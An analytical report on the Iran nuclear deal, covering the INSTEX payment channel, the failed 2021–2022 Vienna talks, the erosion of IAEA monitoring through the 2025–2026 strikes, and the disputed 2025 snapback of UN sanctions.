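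France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) in January 2019, and seven other European states later bought shares. It was meant to offset debts. Suppose a German company sells medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian company buys pistachios of the same value from an Iranian exporter. The Italian company pays the German one in euros through INSTEX. In Iran, the hospital pays the pistachio exporter in rials through a partner company, the Special Trade and Finance Instrument. Both sellers have been paid, and no money has moved between Europe and Iran.

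INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000, in March 2020. In 2017, Iran earned that much from oil in under six minutes, on average. INSTEX's shareholders voted to dissolve it in March 2023.

Each side blamed the other for INSTEX's failure. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the three founders said that European exporters wanted to use the system and that Iran had blocked every later proposal for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Financial Tribune's *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*, said Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* lays most of the blame on Europe. Its writer had co-authored the first public paper proposing such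 a company, so he has reason to fault the execution more than the idea, but his account of the mechanics is persuasive.

Offsetting works only if trade runs about equally in both directions. Once European companies stopped buying Iranian oil, Europe sold Iran far more than it bought, so importers' payments could not cover what exporters were owed. European governments never arranged for anyone to supply the missing euros. They also confined INSTEX mainly to humanitarian goods, which American law already exempted. Iran did refuse to cooperate, as German officials also told their parliament. With Iran's full cooperation, INSTEX could have paid for more medicine, but it could not have replaced the oil trade.

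### Proof and guarantees, 2021–2022

President Joe Biden took office in January 2021, offering to return to the deal if Iran did. By then Iran had learned that legal permission to trade did little good if banks refused to handle the business, and that a new president could withdraw that permission. In February Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, said that the United States had to lift sanctions in practice and not only on paper, and that Iran would verify this before resuming its own commitments.

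Talks began in Vienna that April, with European diplomats carrying messages because Iran would not meet the Americans directly. They paused after Iran elected a new president, Ebrahim Raisi, in June, and resumed in November. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, then said his government wanted proof that Iran could sell its oil freely and receive the money in its own bank accounts. This was a practical test, because a completed transfer shows that the buyer, the shipper and the bank all believe the sanctions have been lifted. But it was slow, and it made the United States answerable for the choices of private banks. The Americans also did not want to lift their sanctions first while Iran held a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

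According to press accounts of the draft in early 2022, Iran would first have stopped enriching uranium above 5% and gained access to about $7 billion of its money in South Korean banks. Waivers on oil sales would have come later. The money would have given Iran an early benefit that it could verify.

Iran's demand for a legal guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again was harder to meet, and the Biden administration said it could not give one. The deal was a political commitment, and the 2015 text promised only that the "U.S. Administration" would refrain from restoring sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". That year, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the agreement with the stroke of a pen. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where 49 of the 50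 Republicans declared in March 2022 that they would not support a restored deal. Even a treaty might not have been enough, since President Trump had taken the United States out of two arms control treaties without asking the Senate.

Negotiators looked for substitutes for a legally binding American commitment to stay in the deal. Press reports described a clause that would give foreign companies time to finish their Iranian contracts if the United States left again. Iran also reportedly wanted to store its newer centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could restart them quickly. Both ideas would have discouraged a second American exit without making it illegal.

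The talks stopped in March 2022, when Russia, newly under sanctions for invading Ukraine, demanded guarantees for its own trade with Iran. Iran and the United States then argued over the American listing of the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation. The EU presented what it called a final text in August. Iran replied by asking for firmer guarantees and an end to the IAEA's inquiry into the undeclared sites. By September the three European governments were publicly doubting that Iran wanted an agreement. Iran's suppression of mass protests that autumn and its supply of drones to Russia ended the remaining political support for a deal.

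### Would a neutral check on relief have helped?

European governments could cite the IAEA's figures on enriched uranium and centrifuges to defend Iran's compliance. Iranian supporters of the deal had no comparable neutral report to answer critics who called sanctions relief a fiction. Each side chose its own evidence, with Western officials citing the published waivers and Iranian officials citing banks that had turned them down. An independent body could have asked banks which payments they refused and why. The United States could then have licensed dollar clearing if that was the obstacle, or Iran could have fixed an Iranian bank's records if those were the problem.

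Those who think Iran had little to complain about reply that the other parties kept their promise to remove legal barriers. Oil exports recovered, frozen money became available, and no government can order a private bank to take a customer. On this view, Iran could have attracted more business by reforming its banks and keeping the Revolutionary Guards out of commerce. The oil figures support this view, and Iran could have made the money-laundering reforms itself. But the United States had kept its rules on dollar payments, knowing how banks would respond.

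The blame cannot be divided precisely on the available evidence, and a better record of relief would not have saved the deal in 2018. The United States announced its withdrawal publicly, so no one needed to detect it. The more serious weakness was that the United States would lose little by leaving. Kahalzadeh traces this to the embargo, which kept American companies out of Iran and so left few people in Washington with a reason to defend the agreement. He proposes licensing up to $25 billion a year of American exports. But the American aircraft maker Boeing signed a contract in December 2016 to sell Iran's national airline 80 planes, with a list price of nearly $17 billion, and this did not stop President Trump from leaving the deal.

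Whether Iran could verify sanctions relief became an issue again in June 2026, when the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end their war. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the memorandum would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them. The US Treasury then allowed Iranian oil sales until 21 August. Gulf News' *US temporarily suspends Iran oil sanctions, says nuclear inspectors to return* quotes Vice President JD Vance saying that no Iranian assets had yet been unfrozen and Araghchi, by then foreign minister, saying that some had been released, but neither gave an amount or named a bank.

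## How was the monitoring dismantled between 2018 and 2026?

When President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, the IAEA was still finding that Iran kept to its main limits. Iran kept admitting inspectors as before for almost three years, though it exceeded the limits on uranium and centrifuges in 2019. In 2021 it closed its workshops and mines to inspectors. From June 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its enrichment plants, it kept inspectors out of those plants too.

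### The American withdrawal

Trump objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported abroad, and that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also said the archive Benjamin Netanyahu had presented eight days earlier proved that Iran had lied about never seeking a weapon.

Trump did not base the withdrawal on a breach of the nuclear limits. The day after he announced it, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Mike Pompeo, Trump's choice for Secretary of State, had told senators in April that he had seen no evidence that Iran was failing to comply. Supporters of withdrawal thought compliance was beside the point because the limits would lapse even if Iran obeyed every rule. That was an argument for better terms, but by leaving, the United States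 lost its vote in the Joint Commission and gave Iran a reason to cut back the inspections that Trump had called too weak.

The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran's car industry and metals trade in August 2018, and on its oil, shipping and banking in November. It let eight countries and territories keep buying Iranian oil until May 2019. That month it threatened to penalise anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium or stored its surplus heavy water. Exports had kept Iran under the 2015 limits on both. Iran could still have diluted its uranium or made less, but complying had become harder and brought less economic benefit.

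On 8 May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the limits on its stocks. He gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking.

### Iran's steps

| Date | What Iran did | Highest enrichment level | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on its stock and enrichment level | 4.5% | Nothing |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | 4.5% | Nothing |
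| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | 4.5% | Nothing |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | 4.5% | Nothing |
| January 2021 | Raised enrichment at Fordow | 20% | Nothing |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring | 20% | Access to mines and workshops; new camera recordings |
| April 2021 | Raised enrichment at Natanz | 60% | Nothing more |
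| June 2022 | Removed 27 cameras and other equipment | 60% | Any recording of centrifuge production |
| September 2023 | Barred several experienced inspectors | 60% | Expertise in enrichment |

Until 2021 Rouhani's government chose steps that it could reverse, and inspectors measured each one. On 27 November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist the IAEA had long wanted to interview, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days parliament forced a change by passing a law that the government opposed. The law required the government to enrich uranium to 20% and install more advanced centrifuges. It also required the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless the other parties restored Iran's banking and oil trade within about two months.

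On 21 February 2021, two days before the cut-off, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor at the IAEA, reached a stopgap agreement in Tehran. The cameras in the workshops would keep running for three months, but Iran would hold the recordings, giving them to the IAEA if the United States lifted its sanctions and erasing them if it did not. The two sides extended the arrangement that May, and in September agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and change the memory cards, which stayed in Iran under joint seal.

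Each extension gave Iran more time. After the September agreement, Western governments dropped a planned rebuke by the IAEA's board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The IAEA gained only a chance of seeing the recordings later, and Iran never handed them over.

Those recordings already had a gap. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, destroying one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaging another. Iran then removed all four. Inspectors never recovered the destroyed camera's memory, and the IAEA installed new cameras only after an agreement that December. By then Iran had resumed production at the workshop.

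In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran over the uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran took down 27 cameras. In 2023 it let the IAEA put some back in workshops at Isfahan but did not share what they recorded.

### Why new cameras could not restore the record

The number of centrifuges outside inspectors' view is a remainder:

H = M − I − S − B

where M is the number made, I the number installed, S the number in store, B the number broken and H the number hidden. With cameras in the workshops, the IAEA knew M. Inspectors could later count I, S and B by walking through the buildings, but they could not go back and count M.

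Suppose the cameras are off for a year. Inspectors return to find 2,500 new centrifuges installed, 300 in storage and 200 broken, which matches Iran's declaration that it made 3,000. The count would also match if Iran had made 4,000 and moved 1,000 to another site. Cameras restored that day would record every rotor made from then on, but they would not show whether those 1,000 existed.

Inspectors could try to reconstruct M from carbon fibre deliveries, production logs and the hours each machine had run. Iran would supply most of this evidence, and it would yield only a range. If inspectors could establish an output of 4,000 only to within 10%, the uncertainty would be 400 machines. Four hundred advanced centrifuges, each doing about five units of enrichment work a year, could turn uranium enriched to 60% into one significant quantity of weapon-grade material in about three weeks. No public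 evidence shows that Iran hid any centrifuges.

The recordings Iran held could have filled most of the gap in the IAEA's knowledge between February 2021 and June 2022, but nothing could fill the gap after Iran removed the cameras. By 2024 the IAEA was reporting that it had lost continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

### What the 60% stock amounted to

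The safeguards agreement still applied to the uranium, and inspectors kept visiting Natanz and Fordow. In January 2023, nearly two years after losing access to the workshops, they made an unannounced inspection of Fordow, which is under a mountain, and found that Iran had changed a few pipes between two cascades without telling them. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later found its information consistent with that explanation.

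They could also see the stock growing. By May 2022 Iran had 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for one significant quantity. It had 182 kg in late 2024 and 409 kg in mid-May 2025, when it was adding about one significant quantity a month. Iran remains the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have made uranium enriched to 60%.

The table is based on the last estimate in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which is for 13 June 2025. The table covers the uranium held as hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use, and uses the same formula and assumptions as the table of enrichment work at the start.

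| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Significant quantities it could yield at 90% | Work for each (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 | 10.5 | about 110 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 1.4 | about 430 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 10.4 | about 1,200 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 1.2 | about 2,100 |

The 60% stock contains 10.6 significant quantities of uranium-235, and enriching it to 90% would leave a little of that in the waste. An operator in a hurry could leave more by stopping when the waste was still enriched to 20%. This would nearly halve the enrichment work but use 49 kg of the stock for each significant quantity instead of 42, so the stock would yield nine.

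These are upper limits, since "up to 60%" may include some less enriched material. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total and estimated the rest from operating records. The uranium enriched to 5% could yield about as much weapons-grade uranium as the 60% stock, but would need more than ten times as much enrichment work. A single cascade of 174 modern centrifuges could enrich enough of the 60% material for one significant quantity in about seven weeks.

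### The war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns for the safety of Iranian sites.

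The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they probably did not destroy the uranium. In February 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the stock of uranium enriched to 60% was intact, much of it in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The stock would fit into a few dozen cylinders the size of diving tanks, which a truck can carry. Inspectors would normally check such material about once a month.

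The IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but it could recover from this more easily than from the gap in its knowledge of centrifuge production, because it knows roughly how much uranium there was on 13 June 2025. If Iran presented 440.9 kg enriched to 60% for weighing, most of the doubt would go away. If it presented 350 kg, inspectors would have to decide whether the rest was under rubble, had leaked away, or was somewhere else.

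### The Cairo arrangement

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo for inspectors to return. It covered every declared facility, including the bombed ones, and Iran was to report on the condition of the bombed facilities and the material in them. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi explaining that Iran would follow its new internal procedures and that neither side's rights under the safeguards agreement would change.

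Later that month the E3 completed the snapback of UN sanctions, and Iran called the arrangement void. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the IAEA reported on 12 November that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the arrangement. Iran did admit inspectors to undamaged sites, and Araghchi, quoted by Al-Monitor (2025), said Iran would cooperate only on those. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked Iran for a full account of its uranium stock, including the locations, and Iran formally ended the Cairo arrangement the same day.

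The IAEA's June 2026 report summarises the letters that followed. On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no uranium. Iran answered that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In February the IAEA asked to see the tunnels at Isfahan because satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance. It also asked to see the new enrichment plant there, whose exact location it still did not know. Iran replied that both had been attacked. The IAEA then offered to study the plant's design documents at an office in Tehran. Grossi advised on verification at the indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February.

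### Were nuclear sites struck again in 2026?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its work there for a second time. Press accounts of the damage differ. AFP reports, such as the one in Hürriyet Daily News, say nuclear facilities were hit in the new war, while Murphy's account for Reuters mentions only the June 2025 strikes. The IAEA's June 2026 report largely resolves this difference for the first three months of the war. The table separates what Iran reported from what the IAEA saw in satellite images.

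| Site | What Iran reported | What the IAEA saw |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Attacks, in letters of 12 and 21 March | Damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant, and to other buildings with no nuclear function |
| Bushehr power plant | Attacks, in letters of 4, 17 and 24 March and 27 April | Damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor |
| Heavy-water plant at Khondab, near Arak | An attack on 27 March | Severe damage |

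So the attackers did strike nuclear sites again, including part of a declared enrichment plant. The IAEA recorded no new hit on a reactor or an enrichment hall. It does not class the heavy-water plant as a nuclear facility, because no nuclear material passes through it, and this probably explains some of the disagreement. Satellite images also cannot show the inside of an underground hall, and the report covers events only up to 4 June. In September Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board that attackers had bombed safeguarded facilities again, but that passage of his statement does not name the facilities.

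### From the memorandum to the Security Council

For a few weeks in mid-2026 the inspectors seemed likely to return. Iran let them into Bushehr from 1 to 3 June, the first visit since the war began, and later that month it signed the memorandum with the United States. In DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026), Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" but gave no date. American aircraft struck Iran again on 8 and 9 July in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The New Arab's *Iran refuses to allow IAEA access to nuclear facilities* (2026), and Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours. That week Iran's foreign ministry ruled out access for the inspectors.

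The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and the agency's statute required the board to report such a finding to the Security Council. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the United States and the E3, the board put off the report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026 to give Iran time. Iran admitted no inspectors between the June 2026 meeting and September.

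On 9 September the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. The vote had little practical effect, because Russia and China could veto any new measure in the Council and Iran gained no new reason to open its sites. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

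Inspectors visited Bushehr once more that month. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to give the agency immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. He also said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair its bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. In his report of 13 November, he proposed "incremental steps" instead of continuing to press for everything at once.

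Neither side had changed its position by the end of November. Murphy reports that the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran's national security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that not "a single particle" of enriched material would leave the country, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks on them (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

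### Is Iran legally excused?

Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the board that Iran had not suspended its safeguards obligations but was unable to perform them. He relied on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that let a state suspend a duty when performing it has become impossible or when circumstances have fundamentally changed. He also said the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons, and he blamed the attackers for the lost continuity of knowledge.

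Sonia Farrey, speaking for the four Western governments, accepted that safety had affected the IAEA's work. But in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), she cited the agency's judgement that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. She also said a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Najafi's case is good for the days when bombs were falling, and the IAEA acted on the same view by leaving. It is much weaker for the eight months between the wars, and it does not explain why Iran closed sites that nobody had hit. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025. By June 2026 Iran was giving the IAEA neither access to nor information about ten of them, including the Tehran Research Reactor. The other three are reactor units at Bushehr. War also does not make it impossible to report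 where the uranium is. Iran's more serious reason for withholding that report is what might happen to the uranium afterwards.

### Did inspections help attackers choose targets?

Iran's mission in Vienna said on 18 November 2026 that attackers could choose targets using what inspectors learned, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its sites to the United States and Israel. The opinion newsletter Savage Minds reports the charge in *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* but offers no evidence for it. Nobody else has published proof that either country used confidential inspection records to plan a strike.

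The attackers hardly needed such records to find the main plants. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, and foreign governments knew about Fordow before inspectors did. Iran says the new Isfahan plant was also attacked. If so, the attackers did not learn its location from the IAEA, which does not know it. Inspectors did know the layout of the underground halls and which cascades made uranium enriched to 60%. Those details could help someone plan a raid, but it is unknown whether anyone passed them on.

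There is a precedent from Iraq. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the monitoring equipment of the UN disarmament commission there to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. American and British aircraft had bombed the country a few weeks earlier. The IAEA worked separately from that commission, but any government deciding whether to admit inspectors in wartime would remember the episode.

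Iran's argument is stronger for future inspections than for past ones. Inspectors who entered Fordow now would learn which machines had survived, and if they found the uranium enriched to 60%, they would learn where it is kept. The IAEA's board has asked the agency to report the locations of Iran's uranium. These reports go to 35 governments, including the United States, and journalists often have copies the same day. American officials have threatened more strikes, and Washington offers up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear sites and the whereabouts of its scientists. Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025.

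The Jewish Press, an American newspaper that supports the strikes, replied in its editorial that openness is the surest protection against attack. But inspectors were visiting Natanz and Fordow regularly until the week Israel bombed them. A better argument is that secrecy increases the danger, because governments that cannot find out where the uranium is will assume the worst and may act on it. Iran may therefore risk attack whether or not it admits inspectors.

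Grossi's statements partly meet Eslami's demand for a condemnation. On the day of the first Israeli attack, Grossi reminded the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and repeated that nobody should ever attack one, but he did not name Israel as the violator. Eslami has also said that Iran has no objection to readmitting inspectors everywhere and that the suspension is a wartime measure. If he means it, the dispute is partly about who would see the inspection results.

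The safeguards agreement obliges the IAEA to protect confidential information. The agency could tell the board how much uranium it had verified without giving the locations, though the board would first have to drop its request for them. Iran would still have to trust the agency's security, and Albright and colleagues report that Iran itself had obtained confidential IAEA papers. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to study the Isfahan plant's design documents in Tehran. This would have kept inspectors away from any target, but the documents would have shown where the plant was. The second war began ten days after the offer.

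## How could UN sanctions be restored, and what happened when that was tried?

In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany (the E3) restored UN sanctions on Iran through snapback, a procedure that let a single participant in the deal bring back the Security Council's old resolutions even if Russia and China objected. Iran responded that month by calling the Cairo arrangement on inspections void.

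### From a complaint to sanctions

Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a participant that thought another was breaking the agreement could take the complaint to the Joint Commission. If talks there and afterwards did not satisfy the complaining participant, it could notify the Security Council. Paragraph 37 of the deal and paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 governed what happened next.

| Step | Time limit | What happens |
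|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days | The participants try to settle the complaint |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both | 15 days | Ministers negotiate; the board gives a non-binding opinion |
| Joint Commission again | 5 days | The participants consider the board's opinion |
| Notice to the Security Council | None | The complaining participant reports "significant non-performance" |
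| Draft resolution | 10 days after the notice | Any Council member may propose one; if nobody does, the Council's president must |
| Vote | 30 days after the notice | The Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief |
| Return of sanctions | Midnight GMT after day 30 | The old resolutions apply again unless the Council has voted to continue the relief |

A complaint could lead to restored sanctions in 65 days, unless the participants agreed by consensus to extend the 15-day limits. Each side in a dispute appointed one member of the advisory board, which also had an independent third member, but nobody had the power to rule on whether a breach had occurred. Neither the deal nor Resolution 2231 defines "significant non-performance". Paragraph 11 of the resolution required only that the complaining state believed it had occurred.

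### Why the Council voted on relief

Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore sanctions, so the negotiators had the Council vote instead on whether to continue the sanctions relief. A veto by the United States, France or the United Kingdom would then end the relief, and the sanctions would return on schedule. Seven members could do the same without a veto by withholding their votes, since a resolution needs nine of the fifteen. Under paragraph 12, the sanctions would also return if the Council never voted.

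This reassured the United States and Europe, which had spent four years persuading Russia and China to vote for sanctions and did not expect to succeed again. When the Council adopted Resolution 2231, the American representative said that "implementation is everything" and pointed to snapback as the remedy if Iran failed to comply, according to the United Nations.

Under the deal, a single Western government could end Iran's relief from UN sanctions on its own judgement. Business had some protection, because restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed, provided the work was consistent with the deal and the UN resolutions. Iran relied mainly on a threat to stop performing its commitments, which paragraph 26 of the deal records and paragraph 37 extends to restored UN sanctions.

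Using snapback, which restored all the old measures together, would therefore probably end the deal it was meant to enforce. The E3 had a reason not to use it as long as they still valued some of Iran's compliance.

### The American claim of 2020

The United States tried first, more than two years after leaving the deal. It wanted to stop the UN restrictions on arms sales to Iran from expiring in October 2020. On 14 August the Council rejected an American draft to extend them. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and eleven members abstained. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments.

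President Trump had announced in 2018 that he was ending American participation in the deal, so the question was whether the United States was still a "participant State". Pompeo relied on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which lists the participants by name, including the United States. The resolution has no provision for removing a state from that list if it leaves the deal. He argued that the right to seek the return of UN sanctions came from the resolution, which was still in force, and did not depend on the American role in the deal.

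Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, told its president that the notice had no effect. They argued that the resolution had named the participants only to describe who was in the deal, and that this gave the United States no permanent right. John Bolton, who had been Trump's national security adviser when the United States was restoring its sanctions, also opposed the attempt because he thought it a mistake to claim a power from an agreement the country had renounced.

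The wording alone allows the American reading, but that reading would let a state abandon every duty in the deal and still punish others for breaking it. Most governments found this implausible, and their view prevailed in practice. Indonesia and then Niger, which held the Council's presidency in August and September, refused to put a draft resolution to a vote. The United States argued that the sanctions would return on day 30 even without a vote, and on 19 September it declared them back in force. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that he could not act while its members disagreed about whether the procedure had begun.

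Almost no one treated the old resolutions as restored. The arms restrictions expired on 18 October 2020, and in December the remaining participants in the deal declared that Resolution 2231 was "fully in force", according to a facilitator's report to the Council. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the US claim that the sanctions had been restored. The negotiators had protected snapback from a veto, but it still depended on the Council's president, UN staff and other governments accepting a notice as valid.

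### The European notice of 2025

The E3 had opened a dispute under paragraph 36 on 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran dropped the last limit on its centrifuges. Later that month Josep Borrell, the EU foreign policy chief who coordinated the Joint Commission, said he was extending the deadlines because the participants needed more time. The dispute never produced a result, and the E3 took it no further for more than five years.

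The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Because the procedure took 30 days, the E3 had to give notice by mid-September. Another reason not to wait was that Russia would preside over the Council in October. In the summer the E3 offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), the E3 said Iran had not engaged with the offer.

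- **28 August:** The E3 notify the Council. They cite more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, thousands of advanced centrifuges and the loss of monitoring.
- **2 September:** China, Iran and Russia call the notice "null and void".
- **8 September:** South Korea, the Council's president, introduces a draft resolution to continue the relief, since no other member has done so.
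- **9 September:** Iran and the IAEA sign the Cairo arrangement. The E3 are not satisfied, because it sets Iran no deadlines and nobody could verify its implementation before the 30 days end.
- **19 September:** The Council rejects the South Korean draft.
- **26 September:** The Council rejects a Russian and Chinese draft that would extend the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months.
- **27 September:** The 30 days end, and at midnight GMT the old resolutions return.

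Both drafts received four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions (Guyana and South Korea). Each fell five votes short, so no veto was needed, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* shows for the first draft. An early version of the Russian text would have barred the Council from acting on the Iranian file during the six months. Russia and China dropped that clause, but Western members still objected that Iran would get more time without giving anything in return.

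UN staff then notified all member states that the old resolutions applied again, a step they had not taken in 2020. Iran protested the notification. The EU restored its own sanctions on Iranian oil and banking on 29 September.

### Was the notice valid?

Iran, Russia and China challenged the notice on two grounds, which the United Nations summarised from their letters in December 2025. The first was procedural. Russia argued that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the dispute procedure and that its members had not agreed on the E3's attempt, and Iran added that the procedure had never been "fully exhausted". The second was that the E3 had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. On this argument, they had failed to deliver the promised trade, sided with the United States after it left, and in October 2023 kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift.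 The underlying principle, which the International Court of Justice stated in a 1971 opinion on Namibia, is that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship.

The E3 replied that a complaint did not need the Joint Commission's approval, and that Borrell had confirmed the opening of the dispute on the day they filed it. The British representative also told the Council that paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance.

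Paragraph 36 allows any participant to refer a complaint, so Russia's point about consensus is weak. Iran's point that the procedure was unfinished has more support, because paragraph 37 requires a notice to describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and no advisory board ever gave an opinion. However, the Council put no such condition in paragraph 11 of its resolution and only encouraged participants to settle disputes through the deal's procedures. If the resolution governs what the Council does, the E3 had met its requirements.

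The argument about the E3's own conduct is harder to answer. But the deal let a participant stop performing in response to another's breach, so the E3 could present the sanctions they kept in 2023 as a response to Iran's enrichment. Iran could say its enrichment was a response to the lost trade, which began with the American withdrawal. Each side's defence depends on who broke the deal first. Unlike the United States in 2020, the E3 had stayed in the Joint Commission and had been performing at least part of the deal. They had the better case on the text, and nine members of the Council accepted it. China's complaint that the American withdrawal had caused the crisis was historically fair, but it did not cancel the E3's right to send a notice.

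No court can settle this dispute without the governments' consent. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but that opinion would not be binding.

### Two versions of the law

The two sides also disagree about whether Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran, Russia and China say it did, citing paragraph 8, under which all its provisions would end that day and the Council would finish its work on the Iranian nuclear issue. The E3 cite paragraph 9, under which the provisions do not end if snapback has already restored the old resolutions. Whether the resolution expired therefore depends on whether the August notice was valid.

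| Matter | E3, United States and most of the Council | Iran, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use exports to Iran | A ban with narrow exceptions | No UN restriction |
| Uranium enrichment | Iran must suspend it | No UN demand |
| Heavy weapons and missile goods | UN embargo | No UN restriction |
| Sanctions committee and Panel of Experts | Back since 27 September 2025 | No longer in existence |
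| The Council's Iranian file | Open | Closed on 18 October 2025 |

The procurement channel ended on either reading. The German toolmaker from the earlier example could no longer ask the UN for permission to sell its milling machine, because the E3 regard such sales as prohibited again. A Chinese competitor would need only any licence its own government required. The governments most likely to obey the pre-2015 controls now apply them again, but the states best placed to supply Iran do not recognise them.

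Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA applies under either reading. But in a letter dated 2 December 2026, Iran objected to the Secretary-General's latest report on Resolution 2231 and denied that the IAEA's head had any basis for reporting under the resolution (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

### A committee without a chair

Snapback restored the old sanctions without a vote, but the bodies that monitor them still needed ordinary decisions, which Russia and China could block. The sanctions committee, which still works by consensus, had not met in the year after its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

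According to Security Council Report, by June 2026 the committee had received 13 requests to exempt payments from the asset freeze and had allowed them all under the no-objection procedure. Russia and China responded to each by writing that they did not recognise the committee. The members did not agree on an American proposal to update the sanctions list, the eight people UN staff had nominated for the Panel of Experts, or the committee's regular report to the Council.

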